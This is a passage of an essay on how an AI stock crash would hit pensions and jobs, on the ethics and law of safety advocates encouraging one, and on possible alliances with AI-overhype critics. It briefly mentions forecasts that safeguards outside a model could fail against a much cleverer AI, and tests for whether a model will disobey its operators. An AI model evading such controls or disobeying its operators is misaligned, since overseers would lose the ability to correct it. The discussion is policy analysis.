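Suppose a nurse keeps $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The fund holds each company in proportion to its market value. Matthew Scherer, in the essay that the LPE Project published, points out that the eight most valuable American companies are all heavily exposed to AI and make up nearly 40% of the index. If those eight lose half their value and every other share stays where it is, the nurse loses

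$100,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 = $20,000.

She probably chose an index fund to spread her risk. But *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) reports that the seven largest technology companies' share of the index grew from 12.3% in 2015 to 36.9% in October 2025. As a result, she has become heavily invested in AI without doing anything.

Her actual loss could be smaller or larger than $20,000. Microsoft and Alphabet have profitable older businesses, so it would take a very bad crash to halve their share prices. But the rest of the market usually falls too when its biggest companies collapse. If the other 60% of her fund fell by a fifth, she would lose another $12,000. The whole index lost 49% after the dot-com peak.

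Some of what she would lose is money she gained from the boom, since AI-related shares produced over 70% of the index's price gains between November 2022 and October 2025, by Storm's figures. That is little comfort if she retires next year. A 30-year-old colleague who pays into the same fund every month would get more shares for her money after a crash, and might come out ahead if she kept her job.

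### Gopinath's estimate

The best-known estimate of the damage to the whole economy comes from Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In an essay for *The Economist*, reprinted in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025), she calculated that a stock market fall as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households over $20 trillion, about 70% of a year's national output. Consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by two, before counting any fall in investment.

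In *The Third Wave*, a speech to an Atlanta Federal Reserve conference in May, Gopinath (2026) raised her damage estimate to 2.5 percentage points of American output and called this "a recession, just purely coming from a wealth shock". One reason is that many more households own shares than in 2000.

The calculation depends on how much people cut their spending when their savings shrink. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year, and 3.5% of that is $700 billion, so her first estimate implies that households spend about 3.5 cents less for every dollar they lose. The estimate also assumes that the whole market falls by about half, but in the nurse's case it fell by only 20%. With a proportionally smaller fall, households would lose about $8 trillion and the economy would lose about one percentage point of growth, which is painful but might not cause a recession by itself.

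Even a loss of trillions of dollars can do little harm if it doesn't last. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, Morningstar reports, and prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England found that the losses hardly spread to other markets.

Most of the $20 trillion would belong to rich people, since the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of household-held shares. But when they put off a new kitchen or a holiday, builders and hotel cleaners who may own no shares lose income too. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for each percentage point of lost output, so Gopinath's 2.5 points would put roughly two million Americans out of work. That is only a rough guess, but it is plausible given what followed the dot-com crash, when American unemployment rose from 3.9%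 to 6.3% in two and a half years, partly for other reasons.

Some of the first jobs lost would be in construction and energy, which Storm lists among the industries in the "blast radius". Gopinath's first estimate excludes these losses because it covers only consumer spending. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure this year equals more than 2% of American output, though much of it pays for chips made abroad and data centres in other countries.

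Gopinath's essay estimated that a crash would also cost foreign investors over $15 trillion, or about 20% of the annual output of the rest of the world, compared with less than 10% after the dot-com crash. In past crises the dollar tended to rise, which reduced the losses of foreign holders of American shares, such as Dutch or Japanese pension funds. She doubts it would rise this time, because foreign investors have less faith in American institutions than they used to.

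She also said in her speech that American household debt has fallen to 67% of national output, from 97% just before the 2008 crisis, and that banks are much stronger. A crash today would therefore probably look more like 2001 than 2008. But federal debt has grown from 40% of output to 108%, which would make it harder for the government to spend its way out of a recession.

### Loans, power bills and empty sites

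A crash would also spread through private credit, which is lending by investment funds directly to companies. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money. In the IMF blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that they have bought more assets that are hard to sell quickly and increasingly rely on the same few managers. In a crisis, many pension funds and insurers might have to sell at once. Scherer adds that the Trump administration recently removed rules that had protected workers' retirement accounts from private fund managers.

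Some of these funds have promised to lend whenever their borrowers ask. If nervous borrowers all drew on those promises, the funds could run short of cash and refuse new loans. A furniture maker with no connection to AI could then lose its financing because a data-centre owner had used the money. Some funds were already limiting withdrawals this autumn, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability.

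The chipmakers also share the lenders' risk, because they often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips that smaller companies pledge as security for loans, according to the Federal Reserve. If chip prices collapsed, the chipmakers would have to pay out on those guarantees just as their sales were falling. The nurse's index fund holds their shares, so it would lose value too. Vamvakidis and Wu examined 14 circular deals since 2023 and found that about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt had been exchanged for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one of the companies that promised this revenue got into trouble, the debt and the shares would lose value together.

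How far this would spread is uncertain. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that euro-area banks might not have much direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but could still suffer because of their close links to other lenders. In the IMF's test of a severe downturn, which isn't specific to AI, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

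People who live near data centres could also lose money in a crash. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI and campaigns against new data centres, says the industry has set things up so that a bubble would be "popping on everyday people", with communities paying for abandoned sites. For example, an electricity company might build a power plant for a data centre and recover the cost from its customers over thirty years. If the data centre closes after five, the remaining customers may have to cover the rest. A county that gave the owner a tax break in return for jobs could also lose those jobs. Finn gives no figure for these costs, which would vary a lot because some contracts make the data-centre owner pay even if it leaves.

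But the boom also harms people. Finn's colleague Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told the Senate Banking Committee that Americans would absorb the losses "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts", as AI draws money away from manufacturers and small businesses. The Bank of England also suspects that borrowing for AI is raising interest rates around the world. A crash could make it easier for small manufacturers to borrow, provided they still had customers.

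### Hoping, foreseeing, warning and pushing

If safety advocates did nothing to cause a crash, they wouldn't be to blame for these losses. But advocates could be involved in a crash in several ways, some worse than others.

Imagine a town with a chemical plant that an engineer called Ruth believes will one day explode. The local savings bank has lent the plant much of its depositors' money, and no government scheme insures the deposits. If the plant goes bankrupt, the town is safe but the depositors lose their savings.

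**Hoping.** Ruth is glad to hear that the plant is in financial trouble. Her gladness harms no one, but the reason for it matters. Suppose a rich buyer offered to close the plant and repay the bank in full. If Ruth would be at least as happy with that, she wants safety and regrets the financial losses. If she would be disappointed that the owners and their lenders got their money back, part of what she wants is for them to lose it. Advocates who welcome an AI crash can apply the same test to themselves.

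**Foreseeing.** Ruth campaigns for a law that would make the plant install expensive safety valves, knowing the cost might bankrupt it. Her campaign doesn't depend on the depositors losing money, because she gets everything she asked for if the plant installs the valves and survives. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be right to cause harm as a side effect of doing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The good must still be large enough to justify the harm.

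Most of what safety advocates do is like this. A law against the largest training runs would almost certainly lower Nvidia's share price, and the nurse would lose some money. Advocates would still be partly responsible for that loss. They should know roughly how large it is, and they should prefer a law that takes effect over two years to one that takes effect overnight if it would protect people about as well.

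**Warning.** A depositor asks Ruth whether the bank is sound. Ruth has read its accounts and tells him she thinks it isn't. He takes his money out, his neighbours follow, and the bank fails. Ruth helped to cause this, but she gave an honest answer to someone who needed it. She owed him accuracy, including about how sure she was.

Central bankers give this kind of warning in public. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy but could threaten financial stability if returns disappoint or public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of respondents saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, reports International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial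 System And Wider Global Economy* (2026), though some were thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks rather than share prices. A campaigner who honestly answers a journalist's question by saying that AI shares look expensive is doing much the same as Bailey, though with less expertise.

Warnings of a bubble help the public as a whole less than they seem to. In a bank run, the first depositors in the queue get their money at the expense of those at the back. Likewise, anyone who sells shares after a warning has to sell them to somebody else, who then bears the risk of a loss. A warning does more good if it comes early enough to stop people from putting new money into a bad investment.

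Now suppose Ruth pushes for a run on the bank because she wants it to bankrupt the plant. She says exactly the same true things, but through a megaphone outside the bank on payday. Her plan now depends on the depositors panicking, and she is using their savings against the plant without asking them.

Ruth's motive matters even to someone who judges actions only by their results, because it affects what else she does. The depositors lose the same amount on the day of the run whatever she was thinking. But suppose she learns that morning that the bank has found new capital. She will tell everyone at once if she only wanted to warn people, whereas if she wants a run, she has a reason to keep quiet. Campaigners who set out to cause a fall in AI shares would face the same temptation every time a company reported good results.

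### What the law forbids

Under securities law, whether a statement is true matters much more than whether the speaker hopes for a crash. The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to statements made in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It forbids anyone to make an untrue statement about an important fact, or to leave out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A speaker violates the rule only if they know the statement is misleading or, in most courts, are at least reckless about it. They can violate it without trading, because courts have applied the rule to public statements that investors could be expected to act on.

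Spreading a lie while betting that a stock will fall is the clearest violation. In August 2000, a 23-year-old named Mark Jakob had lost money betting against Emulex, a maker of computer-network equipment. He sent out a fake press release saying that the company's chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its profits. The shares fell by about 60% within minutes, and he made roughly $240,000. The price recovered most of its loss the same day, once the company denied the story, but people who had sold in the panic lost millions, and Jakob went to prison.

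Campaigners can generally give their honest opinion that AI companies are overvalued, that their revenue forecasts are implausible or that the boom will end badly, and the law doesn't punish an honest forecast for turning out wrong. They can also legally bet against a company and explain truthfully why. But phrasing a claim as an opinion doesn't always protect the person making it. "I think this chipmaker is finished, because its largest customer has cancelled" can still be fraud if the campaigner made up the cancellation or doesn't believe the company is finished.

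The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom are stricter in two ways that matter to campaigners. They cover rumours that the speaker should have known were false. They also forbid people to take a position in a share, give an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on its price, unless they disclose their interest when they give the opinion. Most safety groups hold no such positions, but some people have suggested that donors buy investments that rise when AI shares fall. A donor who did this and then paid for a campaign about the bubble would need legal advice, and would look very bad even if the lawyer approved the plan.

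So the law would allow most of what Ruth said through the megaphone. Whether campaigners should do something similar depends on whether there is a good enough reason.

### Whether it is kinder to burst a bubble early

One possible reason to encourage talk of a bubble is that the crash is coming anyway and will be worse if it comes later. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 樊. Its share of bond sales by financially solid companies outside finance grew from less than 6% to about 31%. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027, from more parts of the financial system. If the companies can't repay it, each month the crash is delayed will leave more lenders with losses.

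History gives this argument some support. *Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015), which covers 17 countries over about 140 years, found that bubbles did far more damage when credit grew rapidly alongside them. The public is also more exposed now that Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq. When the company was private, its investors would have taken most of the losses from a collapse, but a growing share would now fall on ordinary savers. Storm adds that the money invested in a bubble could have paid for roads, bridges and the electricity grid, so a longer bubble wastes more.

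But nobody knows when it is early. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, wondered aloud whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 stood at about 744. It more than doubled to 1,527 by March 2000 and then crashed, but even at its lowest point, in October 2002, it closed at 777. Someone who burst the bubble in 1996 would have spared the people who bought in 1999 their losses, but would also have caused a crash at prices that turned out not to be too high.

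Storm predicted in December 2025 that the AI bubble would burst soon. It may still burst, but AI companies have raised record sums since then. If their revenue eventually justifies the spending, there will have been no bubble, and an early crash would cause needless harm.

A later crash isn't always worse. Vamvakidis and Wu say that governments now have much less room to support the economy because of high debt, inflation and borrowing costs. A crash in 2028 might involve more AI debt but also lower inflation, which would let central banks cut interest rates quickly. A campaigner can't know which of these would matter more. The Bank of Japan had far better information when it raised interest rates in 1989 and 1990 to stop a boom in shares and land, and a decade of stagnation still followed. Its defenders say that it should have acted sooner. They may be right, but the Bank was responsible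 for making that decision, and campaigners are not.

### "Our influence is tiny"

A few nonprofits almost certainly can't crash the stock market, so campaigners might reply that these concerns are exaggerated. But as the earlier calculation of a nine-hour delay suggested, having little influence reduces the benefit as much as the harm. Suppose a crash delays frontier AI by a year, costs households around the world $35 trillion, as in Gopinath's essay, and puts two million Americans out of work.

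| Increase in the chance of a crash | Expected delay | Expected loss of share wealth | Expected rise in US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 53 minutes | $3.5 billion | 200 people |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.8 hours | $35 billion | 2,000 people |
| 1 percentage point | 3.7 days | $350 billion | 20,000 people |

In every row, an hour of delay costs about $4 billion. A campaigner who thinks the delay is worth that much shouldn't cite their small influence as a defense, because it is also a reason not to campaign.

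The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ignoring small chances is a common mistake in moral arithmetic, because a small chance of affecting very many people can matter a great deal. A crash would affect almost everyone with a pension.

### Whether the risk of catastrophe outweighs the losses

Some advocates would accept the damage a crash would do to pensions. They could argue that AI might kill everyone, so the damage would be justified if it helped prevent that.

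If a year's delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, a crash that gained a full year would save eight million lives on average. At $35 trillion, each life would cost about $4.4 million. American government departments commonly accept more than $10 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so on these assumptions the crash would be worth it. The harm would also be less than $35 trillion, because a fall in share prices destroys no houses or factories, and people who buy shares afterwards pay less.

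The problem with this estimate is that it assumes a crash reliably makes people safer. By the formula Tadepalli uses, a developer that lost half its computing power for research but kept its staff would fall about three months behind in a year. If a crash caused only that much delay, the cost per life would rise to $17.5 million. A crash could also increase the danger, for instance by discrediting warnings about AI or leaving companies too poor to test their models properly. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by the amount assumed and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, only a fifth of the expected benefit remains, and the cost per life rises to nearly $90 million. If a crash is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, people lose their savings and are also, on average, in more danger.

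All of these numbers are guesses, and somebody who fears AI more could choose others that favour a crash. But they would still have to explain why they preferred a crash to other ways of reducing the risk. The more lives are at stake, the more it matters that campaigners spend their time on whatever is most likely to work. Helping a legislator write a rule on outside testing is much more clearly connected to safety than persuading investors to sell.

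The nurse also never agreed to risk $20,000 for a few months' delay, and nobody plans to ask her. Advocates can fairly answer that she never agreed to let AI companies risk her savings either, let alone her life. That is a good reason to restrain the companies, but a poor reason for advocates to put her savings at risk themselves.

People sometimes have a right to destroy others' property in an emergency. In 1849, San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a man's house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The owner sued, and in 1853 the Supreme Court of California decided that Geary owed him nothing. The fire was about to destroy the house anyway, and the city had no better way to stop it. Geary was also a public official, whom the citizens could hold to account. Campaigners who tried to crash the market would damage the property of people throughout the economy, without any public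 authority and without knowing where the danger was or whether a crash would stop it.

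## Working with critics who say AI is overhyped

Safety advocates who rule out pushing for a crash may still want help from people who would welcome one. Critics who say AI is overhyped have large audiences, especially on the American left, and they distrust AI companies at least as much as safety advocates do. They also support some of the same laws, but several of them see safety advocates as part of the hype.

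### What the critics believe

Gary Marcus is the critic closest to safety advocates. He doubts that large language models will lead to AGI soon, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he writes that ten or twenty years isn't a lot of time to prepare, and that society should work much harder on AI safety.

Ed Zitron writes mostly about money. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) promotes his long guides to the finances of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a guide to the AI bubble that had reached version 3.0 by June. He also thinks the models are unreliable because they work by probability, as he says in Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*. His record on timing is poor. The Argument links to six times he said the bubble was about to burst, and Luu found that Meta, which he had called a dying company, increased its revenue by 30% in the first half of 2026.

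The AI Now Institute cares most about who controls AI and who pays for its data centres. It wants strict outside scrutiny of AI companies, but treats predictions of AGI as a story that helps them get their way. Matthew Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks fears of extinction are speculative and the bubble is the real danger.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call themselves "AI hype busters", according to KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. They object to the term "AI" and, in their book *The AI Con*, which Eye magazine reviewed, suggest saying "automation" instead and specifying which human activity a machine is taking over. According to the publisher's summary, the book exposes "bogus claims" as well as real harm to jobs, health and the environment. Bender and Hanna see fear of an AI takeover and excitement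 about AI as two forms of the same hype.

Cory Doctorow wants to burst the AI bubble. "Pop it, as quickly as we can," he told an audience in Seattle in December 2025, in a speech that Pluralistic published as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*. Salon (2026) reported in June that he still saw this as the only solution. He thinks the idea that AI might end the world is absurd.

A safety group could therefore work with Marcus on almost anything, but would have to choose its projects with Doctorow or Bender very carefully.

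### Whether warnings are free advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that reinforces the hype about a technology. For instance, someone who warns that a social network can control voters' minds is also telling advertisers that advertising on it works.

Doctorow soon applied the word to AI. "The AI sector is utterly dependent on criti-hype," he wrote, in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes. He argued that the companies spend so much that they must keep promising investors trillions of dollars, and that an AI that could destroy the world sounds as if it could earn that much. In his speech he added that safety rules would cost the companies nothing. He was mocking a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole planet, including people. No company expects any income from turning people into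 paperclips, he said, so banning it wouldn't deter investors.

Safety advocates can reply that they want governments to limit training or delay releases, which would cost the companies a great deal. Whether a warning attracts investors therefore depends on whether they expect anyone to act on it.

Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. She values it at $100 billion. Safety advocates then persuade her that the technology is more powerful than she thought, and she raises the chance to 12%, which makes the company worth $120 billion to her. If she also comes to expect a one-in-four chance that the government will block its products, the value falls to

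0.12 × 0.75 × $1,000 billion = $90 billion.

With these made-up numbers, the warning helps the company unless she puts the chance of a government block above one in six. Doctorow's complaint was probably fair in 2023, when few investors expected strict rules. It is less fair now, since talk of a slowdown sent chip shares down in September.

Marcus makes the broader charge that people who announced that AGI was close, hoping to slow AI down, have "only accelerated it". In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity, which was worth more than the companies' own advertising because it seemed to come from independent people. He says this enormously enriched companies that claimed to care about safety but didn't act on it.

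Marcus argues that it also attracted the military. Early in 2026 Amodei refused to let the US government use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because safety advocates had helped convince Washington that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He fears that armies will now use unreliable AI in war and that many people will die by accident.

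The evidence for this is thin. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of Hegseth's reason. Armed forces also want AI for more routine purposes, such as sorting satellite pictures, and the companies sought their business. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, cites an investigation of military contracts in which a researcher concluded that the developers had worked far more closely with the Pentagon than people realised.

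But Marcus is right about the general danger, because governments that learn of a powerful technology seldom leave it alone. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States later built one. Safety advocates have had a similar experience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned about AI, was part of the reason people founded OpenAI.

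Advocates can answer that if they had kept quiet, only the companies would have told governments what AI might do. They could still take some of Marcus's advice. He objects most to the claim that AGI will arrive within two or three years, and outside testing is a good idea whether AGI is three years away or twenty. A campaigner who talks about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers doesn't need to give a date for AGI.

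### Scherer's case for rejecting the premise

In his essay for the LPE Project, Scherer gives a strategic reason to reject AI hype. He argues that once politicians accept that AI is about to transform the world, they can only debate what follows from that, which favours the technology industry. For example, if the transformation is certain, letting China lead it seems foolish, and stopping data centre construction seems like sabotage.

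Some politicians do reason this way. President Trump rejected the September slowdown for fear of losing to China. But the premise can also lead to the opposite conclusion, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a stronger reason to stop data centres than someone who thinks AI works poorly. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, thinks superintelligence might be possible and has proposed a law to ban it.

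Scherer's argument also depends on AI being weak. He grants that deferring to the premise would make sense "if the premise had merit", so his strategic reason adds nothing for a reader who thinks the premise might be true. His evidence against it includes METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, which METR no longer considers current.

He can warn about a crash without settling what AI will be able to do in 2035. His essay also mentions the many data-centre loans that fall due within a few years, and he could warn savers about those. Safety advocates could fully agree with such a warning, though they would have less to add to it than an economist would.

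### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

Neither side is likely to convert the other soon, but they may not have to. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. When they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more specific one. Two judges can agree that a particular search was illegal even though one cares about privacy and the other about limiting the police.

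*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its distant ones work together like this. It recommends such cooperation when a disagreement won't be resolved soon and action is urgent. One of its examples is the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They stuck to concrete goals, persuaded officials at home, kept up contacts with Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public quarrel in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. Three or four chosen cases can't show how often united groups win, but legislators plausibly find it easier to ignore experts who are insulting each other.

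Stix and Maas also list weaknesses of such an agreement. It can break down suddenly because the partners never worked out where it ends. It may stop them from having an argument that would have led both to a better policy. And if it is vague, they may find that they have agreed on nothing. A statement like "developers should ensure responsible AI" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certificate that requires three named tests.

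Associating with AI safety advocates can also draw criticism, as Sanders has found. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Yudkowsky all support a moratorium on building data centres. Scherer recognised that Sanders saw a possible "alliance of convenience" but still attacked him for it. He called Yudkowsky a doom-monger and stressed Yudkowsky's long relationship with Peter Thiel, a billionaire Trump supporter and early funder of the institute.

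The attack was partly unfair, because Thiel has turned against Yudkowsky and in lectures in 2025 named him as the sort of person who might be the Antichrist. Scherer's other complaints were better. Sanders had published a report saying that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs, a number that came mainly from ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to go through job descriptions. Anyone who wants overhype critics to trust them should avoid relying on a chatbot's estimates of what AI can do.

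Scherer wanted Sanders to change his mind about AI, though he didn't object to the moratorium. He finished by asking policymakers to call "bullshit on AI itself". Advocates can't reach an incompletely theorised agreement with someone who insists on agreeing about the theory first. The meeting also hurt Sanders, because it allowed a critic on his own side to link him to Thiel.

### An agreement between optimists about progress and sceptics

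Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 offer a more encouraging example. *AI 2027* describes how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Narayanan and two other *AI 2027* co-authors then joined them, and Carlini drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

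The five forecasters agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits of frontier models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. They also agreed that rapid AI progress made in secret would be dangerous, although Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that progress will be that fast.

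Their reasons differed a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can manage AI largely through controls outside the model, such as limits on what it may do. The *AI 2027* team expects such controls to fail against an AI much cleverer than its guards. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that society can give speculative risks lower priority. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

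One of the forecasts has already failed, but none of the policies on the list depended on it. All five forecasters expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Little more than a year after they made that forecast, AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. That is awkward for both sides, but auditing a model, for example, still makes sense whether the model turns out better or worse than the auditors expected.

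Still, Kapoor and Narayanan are mild sceptics. They believe AI will be at least as important as the internet, and they signed a statement saying that its spread through the economy is generally good. Zitron would probably reject the first claim, and Bender and Hanna the second. The statement also doesn't call for a slowdown. So it shows that safety advocates can agree with mild sceptics about auditing, but it is weak evidence on whether they could campaign with people who think AI is a fraud.

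### Four demands, and what happens if one side is wrong

Safety advocates and critics who say AI is overhyped can test a possible alliance by asking whether both would still want a law they both support if one side turned out to be wrong about AI. Safety advocates would be wrong if AI never became capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The critics would be wrong if AI became very capable and earned back everything investors had spent on it.

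| Demand | Safety advocates' main reason | Overhype critics' main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new data centres | Less computing power for training | Higher electricity bills and abandoned sites |
| No public bailouts | The government shouldn't pay for a dangerous race | Taxpayers shouldn't pay for speculation |
| Liability for harm | Companies should fear causing a disaster | Companies should pay for faulty products |
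| Testing before release | To find dangerous abilities | To find out whether the product works |

If AI stays weak, residents near a planned data centre will still worry about their electricity bills, but safety advocates will have no reason to oppose it. If AI becomes powerful and profitable, safety advocates will want a moratorium more than ever, but the fear of abandoned sites will disappear. Either way, the moratorium keeps some supporters, but the alliance loses many of its members. A company could also split the alliance deliberately by building its own power plant and promising to pay the county if it abandons the site. That would satisfy many residents, and the company would get its computing power.

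Opposition to bailouts looks easier to share, since neither side wants to rescue OpenAI, but the agreement might not hold if AI turns out to be powerful. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for the company's chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and a White House adviser said there would be no federal bailout for AI. If AI is weak, a bailout wastes money and both sides should oppose it. But if AI is powerful and OpenAI runs out of cash anyway, safety advocates might prefer a public loan, with government inspectors as a condition, to a bankruptcy in which the security staff leave and the models go to the highest bidder. The critics would then feel betrayed, just as Congress was deciding what to do.

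The partners would also have to say whose bailout they oppose. Refusing to lend to OpenAI is very different from refusing to help a pension fund that bought data-centre debt, and Scherer, who worries about retirement savings, might well want to help the fund.

Liability is a much better basis for working with these critics. Unreliable AI injures people by making mistakes, and powerful AI can injure many more. Under liability rules, companies pay according to the harm they cause, so legislators don't have to predict which kind of AI they are dealing with. A broad coalition has already formed around this demand, though its members probably disagree about when AGI will arrive. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute backed a declaration calling for executives to face criminal liability if their products cause serious harm, as Dawn reports. The American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive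 Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders took part in drafting it, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, though. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, and after a market crash it would be worth less. Safety advocates would therefore want to add compulsory insurance, or rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Critics who say AI is overhyped could accept the insurance without expecting such a disaster, because an insurer that agreed with them would charge very little.

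Testing before release is also worthwhile whether or not AI is overhyped, provided that the law names the tests. Safety advocates want to know whether a model can help someone make a virus or will disobey its operators, while critics want to know whether a hospital's new software misses tumours. If the law requires only "appropriate testing", a company can run whichever tests suit it, and each group will think the other got its way. If the law requires both kinds of test, at least one will be useful however capable AI turns out to be.

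Some critics would see government tests for dangerous abilities as criti-hype, meaning criticism that helps promote the technology. If a test finds that a model could help someone make a bioweapon, the company can tell investors that officials have confirmed how capable it is. One answer is to publish all the results, including the tasks the model failed. A report that a model can find flaws in banking software but can't reliably book a hotel room would contain evidence against both those who dismiss AI and those who oversell it.

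### Data centres and the wider public

Safety advocates could also find partners beyond overhype critics. The moratorium is the demand with the most public support, though it does less well in the test. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports several polls from this year. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by *The Economist* and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area, which makes data centres less popular than nuclear power plants. Opinion changed quickly, having been split evenly three ways until February or March.

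Politicians in both parties have noticed the opposition to data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed data centres but moved to pause or restrict them over the summer. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. That is more than a sixth of what the hyperscalers plan to spend this year, but the comparison overstates the effect on AI, because a large project takes several years and companies will finish many of the delayed ones or build them elsewhere. Even so, residents at planning meetings have clearly held up more computing power than any campaign about a bubble, and they did it without a crash that takes a fifth off the value of people's pensions.

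These polls don't show that the public fears superintelligence. People can oppose a noisy building near their homes and still use ChatGPT every day. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk (human extinction or something equally bad) came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

Transformer uses that result to argue that the safety movement needs a broader public. The movement spent years talking mainly to researchers, executives and officials. Its March protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they join forces with people who are angry about surveillance, data centres, and AI's effects on jobs and children. He thinks all these complaints arise because a few unaccountable billionaires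 have too much power.

Anton Leicht disagrees. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will become an "omnicause" and drop extinction risk when it has to compromise. He would rather protect advocates' reputation as experts and the public's vague support for regulation. The article argues that a concern that already ranks last has little to lose by joining a coalition. That is true of votes, but advocates could still lose their reputation as experts. Congress might ask a small group of specialists to help write a testing law, but it would be less likely to ask them if they had spent the year claiming that data centres poison the water supply.

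A broad movement is also hard to control. John Sherman, a television producer who now campaigns about AI risk, wants to "run full speed ahead" towards worried parents and neighbours. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public outreach and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

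Advocates may not need overhype critics to win public support. A teachers' union or a group of residents can support a law without believing that AI is useless, and most of them have no theory of AI to defend. Zitron and Doctorow have built an audience around such a theory. They could bring that audience to a campaign, but they would find it harder than a union or residents would to campaign alongside someone who says AI might soon outsmart everyone.

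### Whether the slowdown call was cover for money trouble

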